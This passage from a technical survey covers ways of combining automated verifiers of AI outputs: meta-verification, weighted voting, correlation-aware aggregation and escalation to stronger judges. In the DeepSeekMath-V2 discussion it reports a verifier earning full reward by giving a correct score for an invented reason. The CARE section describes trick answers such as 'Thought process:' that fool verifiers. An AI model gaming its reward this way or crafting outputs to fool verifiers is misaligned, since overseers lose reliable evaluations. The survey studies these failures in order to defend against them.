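False objections can look as specific as real ones. In the programming tasks of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics traced a correct program wrongly and based an objection on the faulty trace. *Theorist Toolbox* reports false alarms from mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality. It treats every objection as a lead for a human to check.

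Another option is to verify the objections automatically. *Colombo* (2026) describes an automated research system that does this for counterexamples. A counterexample counts only if it satisfies the claim's assumptions and contradicts its conclusion.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) developed a more general method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to write and check proofs. Experts scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, the same scale as NVIDIA's olympiad system. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and scored it, earning a higher reward the closer its score came to the experts'. But if a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving it 0 for an invented reason.

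The researchers closed the loophole with meta-verification, in which a model reviews the analysis instead of the proof. It checks whether each reported defect exists and whether the defects justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported defects are unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and the score and wording are also right. When the verifier's reward included this rating, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores it gave to proofs were no less accurate. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the improvement, so the true gain may be smaller.

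Meta-verification guards only against false objections. It can't add an objection that the verifier missed, because its instructions treat an analysis that reports no defects as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors.

Shao and colleagues then used these checks to label new proofs without human help:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof, each with a score.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model writes *m* meta-verification reviews. The analysis stands if a majority of them confirm it.
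3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem stands in any analysis, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

For example, suppose that *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and that five analyses give a proof a score of 1, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. If at least three of the five reviews confirm each of the two zeros, the proof gets 0, although most analyses found nothing wrong. If the reviews confirm only one of the zeros, the proof goes to a human or is discarded. If they confirm none of the three objections (the two zeros and the 0.5), it gets 1.

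This rule combines a veto with a majority vote. Approvals of the proof can't outvote a confirmed objection, but a majority decides whether each objection is real. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Discarding doubtful proofs is easy in training because the model can always write more, but a developer who has to decide on one particular doubtful output must reject it or escalate it.

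The procedure assumes that a named objection is easier to judge than a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this with one model, gpt-oss-120b, on research-level solutions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual objections. The comparison is not exact, because humans labeled the solutions and another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the objections.

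Their own system is similar to DeepSeek's. One step splits a solution into parts and lists possible errors in each. A second step examines every listed error 16 times and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if any error gets enough "substantial" votes. The researchers compared this with 16 ordinary reviews of the whole solution, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions.

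| Dataset | Flawed solutions caught by counting reviews | Flawed solutions caught by checking objections |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

An any-veto rule over the 16 ordinary reviews rejected more than 10% of valid solutions on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, both with this model and with GPT-5-mini. The figures in the table are best cases, since the researchers set the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing. In a more realistic test, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. Counting reviews then caught none of the 58 flawed solutions, while checking objections caught 45 and wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid ones.

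A real error may be too small to justify rejection. Nie and colleagues ran their system, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve an important mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after the mistakes were corrected. A rule that rejected a paper for any real error would have rejected all of them. Barkallah and colleagues address this by giving a separate model all the reported errors and a description of how strict to be, and having it decide the verdict. An editor about to publish a paper might want to hear about every error, while someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true might not.

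### Requiring 64 passes

For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues used unanimity to decide when a proof was finished. Their system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and writes 64 analyses of each. It picks the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report problems. The model uses each pair to write a revised proof. The process repeats for up to 16 rounds and stops early if one proof passes all 64 checks.

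The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded the final proofs. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the others the model usually found real flaws in its own proofs.

Such a long run of checks can catch flaws that a single check would almost always miss. If each check has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, a flawed proof passes all 64 only about 4% of the time. But false objections accumulate in the same way. If each check wrongly objects to a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. And if the model can't recognise a flaw at all, running the check 64 times is no better than running it once.

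False objections do less harm in this system than in a simple filter, because a rejected proof goes back for revision. When no revision is possible, a strict veto is less attractive. Lin and colleagues let one fatal defect reject a proof during revision, but they used a majority rule to choose between two finished proofs from different models. They submitted the first proof if at least five of eight reviews judged it correct, and the second one otherwise. With this rule, they solved 71.0% of 300 research-level problems, compared with 55.0% for the better model alone.

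## Learned weights: the case for trusting some verifiers more

Majority votes and vetoes count every verifier equally, even when one is much better than the rest. Suppose three verifiers err independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, so a developer would do better to use the first verifier alone. Learned weighting gives reliable verifiers more influence without discarding the information that weaker ones can add.

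### How much each verdict should count

Suppose a verifier is right with probability *p*, on good and bad outputs alike. As in the earlier examples with independent errors, its approval multiplies the odds that the output is good by *p*/(1 − *p*), and its objection divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each verifier's weight is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

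The stack adds the weights of the verifiers that approve and subtracts the weights of those that object. If good and bad outputs are equally common, and accepting a bad output is as harmful as rejecting a good one, it should accept an output when the total is positive.

With natural logarithms, accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% give weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first verifier outvotes the other two, whose weights add up to 0.81. If it approves and they both object, the odds that the output is good still rise by a factor of 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4.

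When accuracies are known but unequal, the optimality proof by Ai and colleagues supports using these weights instead of a plain count. They also show that the weighted vote beats the best single verifier whenever that verifier's weight is smaller than the others' combined weight. For example, suppose one verifier is right 90% of the time (weight 2.20) and four are right 70% of the time (weight 0.85 each). The weighted vote follows the strongest verifier unless all four others disagree with it. It is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the strongest verifier alone and 89.0% for a majority vote.

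### Different weights for approvals and objections

A verifier's approvals and objections can differ in strength, as the previous section showed, so they deserve different weights. For a verifier with false-accept rate *a* and false-reject rate *r*, these are

approval: log((1 − *r*) / *a*)  
objection: log((1 − *a*) / *r*).

Two verifiers from the first section show the difference: the reward model AceMath-7B-RM (*a* = 2.0%, *r* = 39.2%) and the language-model judge tested on MATH-500 (*a* = 33.6%, *r* = 16.2%).

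| Verifier | Weight of an approval | Weight of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3.41 | 0.92 |
| Language-model judge | 0.91 | 1.41 |

Assuming independent errors, the odds that an answer is correct rise about sevenfold when the reward model accepts it and the judge rejects it, but barely change when the verdicts are reversed. A simple count would treat both cases as ties.

The formula also determines how many objections are enough to reject an output. The total starts at log((1 − *b*)/*b*), where *b* is the base rate. For the five lenient verifiers from earlier sections, which each catch 25% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones, an approval adds 0.24 and an objection subtracts 1.61. When 10% of outputs are bad, the total starts at 2.20. It stays positive after one objection and four approvals (1.53) but not after two objections and three approvals (−0.31), so the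 best rule is a veto by two. When 68.5% are bad, the total starts at −0.78, and a single objection is enough to reject. Vetoes and majority votes are therefore special cases of weighted voting, and the error rates and base rate determine which one to use. If one kind of error is more harmful, the threshold moves away from zero.

### Estimating reliability without labels

With a calibration set, a developer can count each verifier's errors. Without one, it is still possible to learn something from how often the verifiers agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where several observers may describe a patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to verifiers, it works like this:

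1. Guess which outputs are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each verifier's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the guess.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A calculation with three verifiers shows why agreement contains this information. Each approval counts as +1 and each objection as −1, and the true answer is coded the same way. If a verifier is right with probability *p*, its verdict multiplied by the truth averages *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is called the verifier's edge here. If two verifiers err independently, the product of their verdicts averages the product of their edges, because the truth multiplied by itself is always 1. A developer can measure the average product of their verdicts without labels.

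Suppose the average products are 0.48 for verifiers A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's edge:

(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means it is right 90% of the time. B's edge is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and C's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time.

An edge of −0.8 for A would fit the numbers equally well and would give the three verifiers accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. The method therefore has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance. It is also unstable when a verifier is close to chance, because it then divides by a number near zero.

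Shared errors distort the estimates most. Suppose that A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 80% of the time, but B and C always give the same verdict. The average products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. The same calculation gives A an accuracy of 74% and B and C an accuracy of 100%, so the best verifier appears to be the worst.

### Weaver: weighting 33 verifiers

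Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues applied this idea on a larger scale in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2026). Their system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, writes 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picks the one most likely to be correct.

The verifiers use different scales, so Weaver first rescales each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then turns the scores into verdicts using a threshold set with a small labelled sample. Converting them this way loses some information. With plentiful labels, regression on the raw scores did 2.9 to 6.4 points better than regression on the verdicts.

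Weaver then drops verifiers that give nearly the same verdict on everything. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it removes any verifier that approves less than 20% or more than 80% of them. If less than 20% of the answers are correct, it removes only verifiers that approve more than 80%. If more than 80% are correct, it removes only verifiers that approve less than 20%.

To fit the weights, Weaver records how often each pair of verifiers both approve, both object or disagree. It then searches for the error rates that best reproduce these frequencies and each verifier's overall approval rate. This extends the three-verifier calculation to a large panel and to separate error rates for good and bad answers, but it still assumes independent errors.

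On four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, Weaver chose among 100 answers to each question and picked a correct one 87.7% of the time on average. The first answer was correct 68.4% of the time, and the most common answer 72.2%. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions, so Weaver came close to the highest score possible by choosing among them.

Much of that improvement comes from simply having many verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver beat equal weighting of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 points, with the largest gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Filtering also raised Weaver's average, from 79.4% with no filter to 85.2% after dropping verifiers at both extremes. But the best filter varied by dataset. Dropping both extremes worked better than dropping only the verifiers that mostly objected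 on GPQA (72.7% against 60.6%), but worse on MATH-500 (90.8% against 93.4%).

The panel was also well suited to weighting. The verifiers' accuracies differed by up to about 30 points, and the average correlation between two verifiers' scores was only about 0.03. Verifiers that all tracked correctness closely would correlate much more strongly, so many of these must have been weak, and equal weights gave them too much influence.

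Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. A developer could run the 33 verifiers once to produce training data, then use the small model from then on. However, the small model also learns Weaver's mistakes.

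### Four ways to combine checks on room layouts

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), who didn't build Weaver, provide a useful test in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*. They studied 26 tasks in which an AI system designs a furnished room or a poster to match a description, such as a bedroom with identical nightstands placed symmetrically. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs that measure positions, sizes and overlaps to check whether a layout matches the description. A user labelled about ten layouts.

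The researchers compared equal votes, regression on the labelled layouts, the single program that did best on those layouts, and Weaver. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of accepted layouts that are good with the share of good layouts that are accepted. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Rooms | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Regression | 0.77 | 0.69 |
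| Single best program | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Weaver was best or tied for best on 18 of the 26 tasks. Equal votes did well on most tasks but failed badly on a few where most of the programs were too strict. On one poster task, equal votes scored 0.06, while regression scored 0.93 and the single best program 0.95. GPT-5.4 had few labelled examples of good layouts when it wrote the programs, so many of them rejected good layouts.

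Weaver's standard filter failed on these tasks, so Zhang and colleagues used the labelled layouts to remove unreliable programs first. They describe this filtering step as part of the Weaver procedure, so some of Weaver's lead over equal votes may come from the filtering rather than the weights.

They also replaced the programs with four language models, which were given either a picture of the layout or a written description. Weaver did worse than equal votes in three of four comparisons and tied in the other. On room layouts described in text, it scored 0.25, compared with 0.49 for equal votes. With only four verifiers, some of them poor, it is hard to tell from their agreement which to trust. Every method did better with the programs than with the language models, so improving the verifiers helped more than changing how to combine them.

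### How many labels are enough?

Small calibration sets can produce very inaccurate weights. A verifier that is right 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of judging ten out of ten labelled outputs correctly, which makes its estimated weight infinite. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiments, cutting the labels to 1% of the data lowered the accuracy of supervised weighting by 20.1 points on average. Zhang and colleagues found that even with 50 labelled layouts, regression did not reliably catch up with Weaver.

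Methods based on agreement need fewer labels, but Weaver still uses some to set thresholds and estimate how many answers are correct. Five to ten labelled questions were enough, but each question has 100 answers, so labelling them all means judging 500 to 1,000 answers. This is easy when a program can compare each answer with a reference, but for long proofs an expert might have to read every one.

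A developer with few labels can use them to choose between ways of combining verdicts, which requires much less information than estimating a weight for every verifier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests using a small trusted set to choose between majority vote and several specialised filters. Fewer labels may also be enough when the aim is to measure a model's overall quality. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the regression correction for feedback on student programs beat every voting rule even with the smallest calibration set tested.

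When labels are available, keeping only the best verifiers may be a mistake. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that using the full panel can work better if the goal is an accurate probability and not just a verdict. A weak verifier may rarely change the verdict but still help make the probability more accurate.

### Evidence that should count against an answer

In the log-odds formula, a verifier that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its approval counts against an output. This can help, since a verifier that is right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time with its verdicts reversed. But with few labels, the formula may reverse a useful verifier by mistake. A verifier that is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting four or fewer of ten labelled outputs right. When labels are few, dropping a verifier that scores below half is safer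 than reversing it.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found a more practical use for negative weights. In their experiments, a language model wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, gave each solution a score between 0 and 1. A common method adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Five poor solutions that reach the same answer and score 0.2 each can beat one good solution that scores 0.9.

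Kuang and colleagues show that a solution's weight should depend on how much more common its score is among correct solutions than among wrong ones. It should also depend on how often the model that wrote the solutions gets that question right. Low scores are more common among wrong solutions, so they should usually have negative weights. One of their simpler formulas gives a solution with score *s* the weight

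log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − log(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is a cutoff chosen with labelled data. With a cutoff of 0.5, each solution that scores 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, and the one that scores 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. The good solution now wins easily, and repeating a poor solution only makes its answer less likely to win.

Across 35 combinations of five language models and seven reward models, this formula matched the best accuracy of the common method with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. The benefit varied widely between reward models. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, the formula raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 62.6% for one but only from 57.4% to 57.6% for another.

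### When the generator changes

Weights describe how a verifier performs on a particular kind of work. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs and accepts 20% of bad ones, so an approval has a weight of 1.50. The model producing the outputs is then replaced by one whose mistakes are harder to spot. If the verifier now accepts 60% of bad outputs, its approval should have a weight of only 0.41. A stack that keeps the old weight will accept too much bad work.

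Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights depended on which model wrote the solutions, even when the reward model stayed the same. The best weights also varied from question to question, and the researchers' attempts to train a model to predict them for each question did not work well.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes weights that depend partly on which model the verifier is checking. Each verifier starts with a competence score from a calibration set. The method then reduces a verifier's weight if its behaviour closely matches that of the other verifiers or of the model it is checking. The same verifier can therefore have a high weight for one model's work and a low weight for another's.

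Applying weights to a new academic subject may be less of a problem. Kuang and colleagues fitted weights on one subject and used them on others, with the same generator and reward model. Average accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.8% for weights fitted on the subject being tested and 57.6% for the raw scores. Methods that learn from agreement have an advantage when the generator changes, because a developer can refit the weights on new outputs with only a few labels.

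### When verifiers share a bias

Knowing each verifier's accuracy is not enough to set the weights if some verifiers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, and the last two always agree. If their errors were independent, the correct weights would be 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39. With those weights, the identical pair outvotes the best verifier whenever they disagree with it, so the combined verdict is right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the best verifier alone.

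*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that the Dawid–Skene method did worse than majority vote on one of its datasets because the verifiers' errors were strongly correlated. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared the two methods on six datasets, with 11 to 20 small language models as verifiers. Dawid–Skene did better on three and worse on the other three. On two datasets where the verifiers judged which of two replies was better or safer, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with about 70% for majority vote.

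CARE tries to separate an answer's quality from other features, such as its length, that influence many verifiers at once. It first examines which verifiers' scores move together. This pattern comes partly from links between particular verifiers and partly from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. CARE separates the two and uses the links to sort the verifiers into three groups that are roughly independent of each other. It then uses how scores vary together across all three groups to estimate how each verifier responds to each hidden factor. Finally, it selects the factor to treat as quality.

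The version of CARE designed for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences beat majority vote on all six datasets, by 3 to 21 points. It also helped with answers designed to fool verifiers. When the "answer" was just the words "Thought process:", majority vote accepted it 67.4% of the time and CARE never did. CARE accepted five other trick answers between 0% and 49.6% of the time, so some tricks still often worked.

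Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, took a different approach. They estimated how strongly each pair of verifiers tends to vote together and allowed this to differ between the two possible true answers. If verifiers often approve the same bad outputs, for example, a joint approval from them counts for less. They tested the method without labels on six language models:

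| Task | Equal votes | Weights that assume independence | Weights that allow for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Weighting by accuracy alone gained one to three points, and allowing for dependence gained another seven or eight. Allowing for dependence requires estimating many more parameters, though, and these results came from tasks with 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled examples each.

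CARE normally assumes that quality is the factor with the strongest influence across all the verifiers, a weakness that matters especially for work people can't easily check. If the verifiers can't follow a long proof but all rate confident, well-organised proofs higher, the strongest factor may be presentation. CARE would then give the most weight to the verifiers that respond most to presentation. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify which factor is quality, but someone must be able to rate those examples correctly.

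## Escalation: the case for passing disputed items to a better judge

Votes, vetoes and weights must produce a decision from the existing verdicts, even when those verdicts barely favour one side. Escalation sends such cases to an adjudicator, who may be too slow or expensive to check every output but can check a tenth or a third of them. Escalation therefore works best when most of the verifiers' errors are among the escalated outputs.

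### When a review is worth its cost

The usual rule for deciding what to escalate goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In pattern recognition, the paper's field, to "reject" a case means to decline to decide it, which corresponds to escalating it here.

Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, given everything the verifiers have reported. Suppose that a false accept costs 20, a false reject costs 1, and a review costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

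| Action | Expected cost | Cost if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20*p* | 2.0 |
| Reject | 1 − *p* | 0.9 |
| Escalate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 2.5% (20*p* < 0.5), and rejecting does when *p* is above 50% (1 − *p* < 0.5). Between those two values, the stack should escalate.

Without review, the stack would accept below 1/21, or 4.8%, and reject above it. At that threshold, either decision has an expected cost of 0.95, so a review that costs more than 0.95 is never worth it. If both errors cost 1, the limit falls to 0.5, which is why *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers only review costs below 0.5.

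Adjudicators also make mistakes, which reduces the value of escalating. If the adjudicator accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones, escalating costs 0.5 + 2*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Escalation is then the cheapest action only when *p* is between about 3% and 15%, rather than between 2.5% and 50%.

The rule needs a good estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

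Even with correct probabilities, the rule can escalate an output that every verifier accepts. The five lenient verifiers from earlier sections each catch 25% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent and 10% of outputs are bad, *p* is 58% after two objections, 18% after one and 3.3% after none. With the costs above, the stack should reject after two objections and escalate after one or none, because even five acceptances aren't strong enough evidence to justify the risk of a false accept. If only 5% of outputs were bad, *p* would be 1.6% after five acceptances, and the stack could accept.

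### What triggers an escalation

Most systems use a simpler trigger instead of estimating *p*, and the simplest is any disagreement. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case separately, and a case goes to GPT-6 Astra if they differ on any label.

This trigger works less well for large panels. If 16 verifiers each wrongly object to 5% of good outputs and err independently, at least one of them will object to 56% of good outputs. A developer with a panel of this size might escalate only narrow votes, such as those from 6–10 to 10–6.

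Low confidence is another common reason to escalate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, collects three verdicts on each case. It flags a case for human review if the verdicts are not unanimous, there is no clear result, or the average confidence behind the winning verdict is below 0.8. It uses confidence only to choose cases for review and does not treat 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small model compares two answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. If its preference changes, the system always escalates the comparison.

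A verdict can also be missing or unreadable. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reran the fewer than 2% of calls that did not return a readable score. Rerunning a verifier is reasonable in that case, but not just because its verdict is unwelcome, since repeated tries let more bad outputs through. If a verifier has an independent 30% chance of accepting a bad output on each run, giving every rejected output two more tries raises the share of bad outputs accepted to about 66%.

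### Where to send a disputed output

The best next step depends on why the verifiers disagree. Rerunning a verifier helps if the disagreement is due to chance, but a different model is more useful if that verifier tends to miss a particular kind of flaw. If the verifiers were given different evidence, the adjudicator should get all of it. A human is the natural choice when the dispute is about which standard to apply, since more model verdicts won't settle what the user wants.

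The adjudicator can work with or without seeing the earlier verdicts. Seeing them may direct its attention to the right place, but it may also lead it to repeat their mistakes. One compromise is to show it the verdicts only after it has reached its own answer. In EviSearch, a system for collecting data from clinical trials, the model that settles disagreements has to extract each value itself before it sees the other models' answers.

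### What a third opinion adds

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used two models to judge whether answers to factual questions matched a reference, and called a third only when the two disagreed. With yes-or-no verdicts, the third must match one of the first two, so it decides the result. This gives the same result as a majority vote of all three models, with fewer calls.

Badshah and Sajjad had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B judge each answer, and GPT-3.5-turbo broke ties. In all 16 combinations of dataset and answering model they tested, the combined verdict agreed with the human majority more closely than any of the five models did when judging alone.

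Passing only disputed outputs to a stronger third model improves accuracy as well as limiting how often that model is used. Suppose the first two verifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. They are both right on 64% of outputs, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. If the third is also right 80% of the time, the combined verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If the third is right 95% of the time, this rises to 94.4%, almost as good as using the third model on every output, though it judges less than a third of them. A perfect third model would raise accuracy only to 96%, because the 4% of outputs on which both verifiers are wrong would never be passed to it.

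### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A system can also escalate an item when a single verifier's confidence is low, without needing two verifiers to disagree. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with a statistical guarantee. The task is to predict which of two texts most human annotators would prefer. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system leaves the pair undecided.

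Models tend to overstate their confidence, so the researchers estimated it with "simulated annotators". They put five examples of one person's preferences in the prompt and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They repeated this with examples from four other people and averaged the five probabilities for each answer. The higher average is the confidence, and it is close to 50% if the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, the typical gap between confidence and agreement with humans fell from 22 to 9.5 percentage points.

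The researchers then set a threshold for each model using a calibration set, usually of 500 pairs:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count how often the model disagrees with the human majority on pairs above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which allows for bad luck in a small sample.
4. Lower the threshold in steps and keep the last one before the bound exceeds the user's limit.

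The upper bound is important when there are few labels. If a model disagrees with humans on 12 of 200 pairs, the observed rate is 6% and the 90% upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold meets a 10% limit. If it disagrees on 3 of 50, the observed rate is still 6%, but the upper bound is about 13%, so the threshold fails.

If the target is 90% agreement with people and the allowed failure rate is 10%, the procedure should meet the target for at least nine in ten calibration sets. The target is an average over all the pairs the system decides, so agreement may be much lower on some kinds of pair. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration set and that disagreement with people becomes more common as confidence falls. Because it covers only agreement with people, it helps little with work whose correctness people can't judge.

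In tests on summaries, the system met a 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and decided 55.7% of the pairs. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence met the target in only 42.0% of splits. On chatbot conversations, the system met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits and decided 63.2% of pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions. The guarantee also held when the calibration pairs and the test pairs came from different models.

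Whether escalation saves money depends on how many simulated annotators the system uses. With five, the chatbot test cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 and still met the target in 90.3% of splits.

### How the guarantee has held up

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer open models and found that higher confidence does not always mean closer agreement with humans. They then trained a small network to estimate confidence. Its training data are pairs of cases, and it has to score the case where the model agreed with humans clearly higher than the one where it didn't. The table shows how often each method met an 85% target, which each should meet at least 90% of the time.

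| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The trained network was better on all four datasets but still fell well short on two. A developer therefore can't rely on the guarantee without checking that its assumption holds for their own task. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that the assumption also fails as the number of candidate answers grows beyond two. It splits the choice into two steps to restore the assumption.

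Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) tested escalation with much stronger models. Their first verifier was JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. It costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra, the adjudicator. JEV judged 1,610 pairs of answers in both orders, and the system escalated a pair if JEV's average confidence was below 0.9, a threshold fixed in advance.

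| Pairs | JEV alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mostly ordinary preferences) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% |
| JudgeBench (difficult correctness) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% |

On RewardBench, escalation beat the adjudicator because the two models made different mistakes and JEV was usually right when it was confident. Overall, the system cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for everything. On JudgeBench it had to escalate most pairs, so it saved only a third of the cost.

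Cases that are hard for the first verifier are often hard for the adjudicator too. In a larger set of 4,850 judgements, GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of those where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9. On the rest, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. Escalation therefore still helped, but the adjudicator's overall accuracy is too optimistic an estimate of its accuracy on disputed cases.

The threshold also has to suit the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the adjudicator, the researchers' procedure chose a threshold of 0.7, which made accuracy on JudgeBench 4.8 points lower than using the adjudicator alone. Only 32 of the 96 calibration pairs came from JudgeBench. Using a cautious bound, as Jung and colleagues do, and about 100 labels from the target task reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

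Escalation saves less when the first verifier is weak, because more cases must go to the better judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a system that started with the small model Kev-4B came within one point of Claude Opus on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, but had to escalate 80% of the cases. Starting with a newer version of JEV gave similar accuracy with only 10% escalated.

### Choosing what people should review

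*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to choose which values a human reviews. The system fills in a table with 133 facts about each published trial of treatments for a type of prostate cancer. One agent reads the whole publication, including images of its pages, while another searches the text and reads only the pages it retrieves. A third agent settles their disagreements, and a separate verifier rereads the cited page to check whether it supports the value. Values go to a human if the first two agents disagree on them or the verifier can't reproduce them.

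This queue contained 15.6% of the table's cells and 40% of its errors. If the reviewer corrected every error in the queue, accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of cells at random would raise it only to 93.0%. Both improved accuracy figures assume a perfect reviewer, so they are upper limits.

The researchers also tried giving the rereading verifier a veto, so that the table left out any value the verifier couldn't reproduce. Of the values this removed, 53% were correct, because the verifier sometimes failed to find them on the page. When this kind of verifier objects, it is therefore better to check the value again than to reject it.

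The system in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) ranks outputs for review instead of choosing a fixed set. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences with translations into formal logic. The researchers checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries by hand and found that about 42% of the translations in each sample were wrong.

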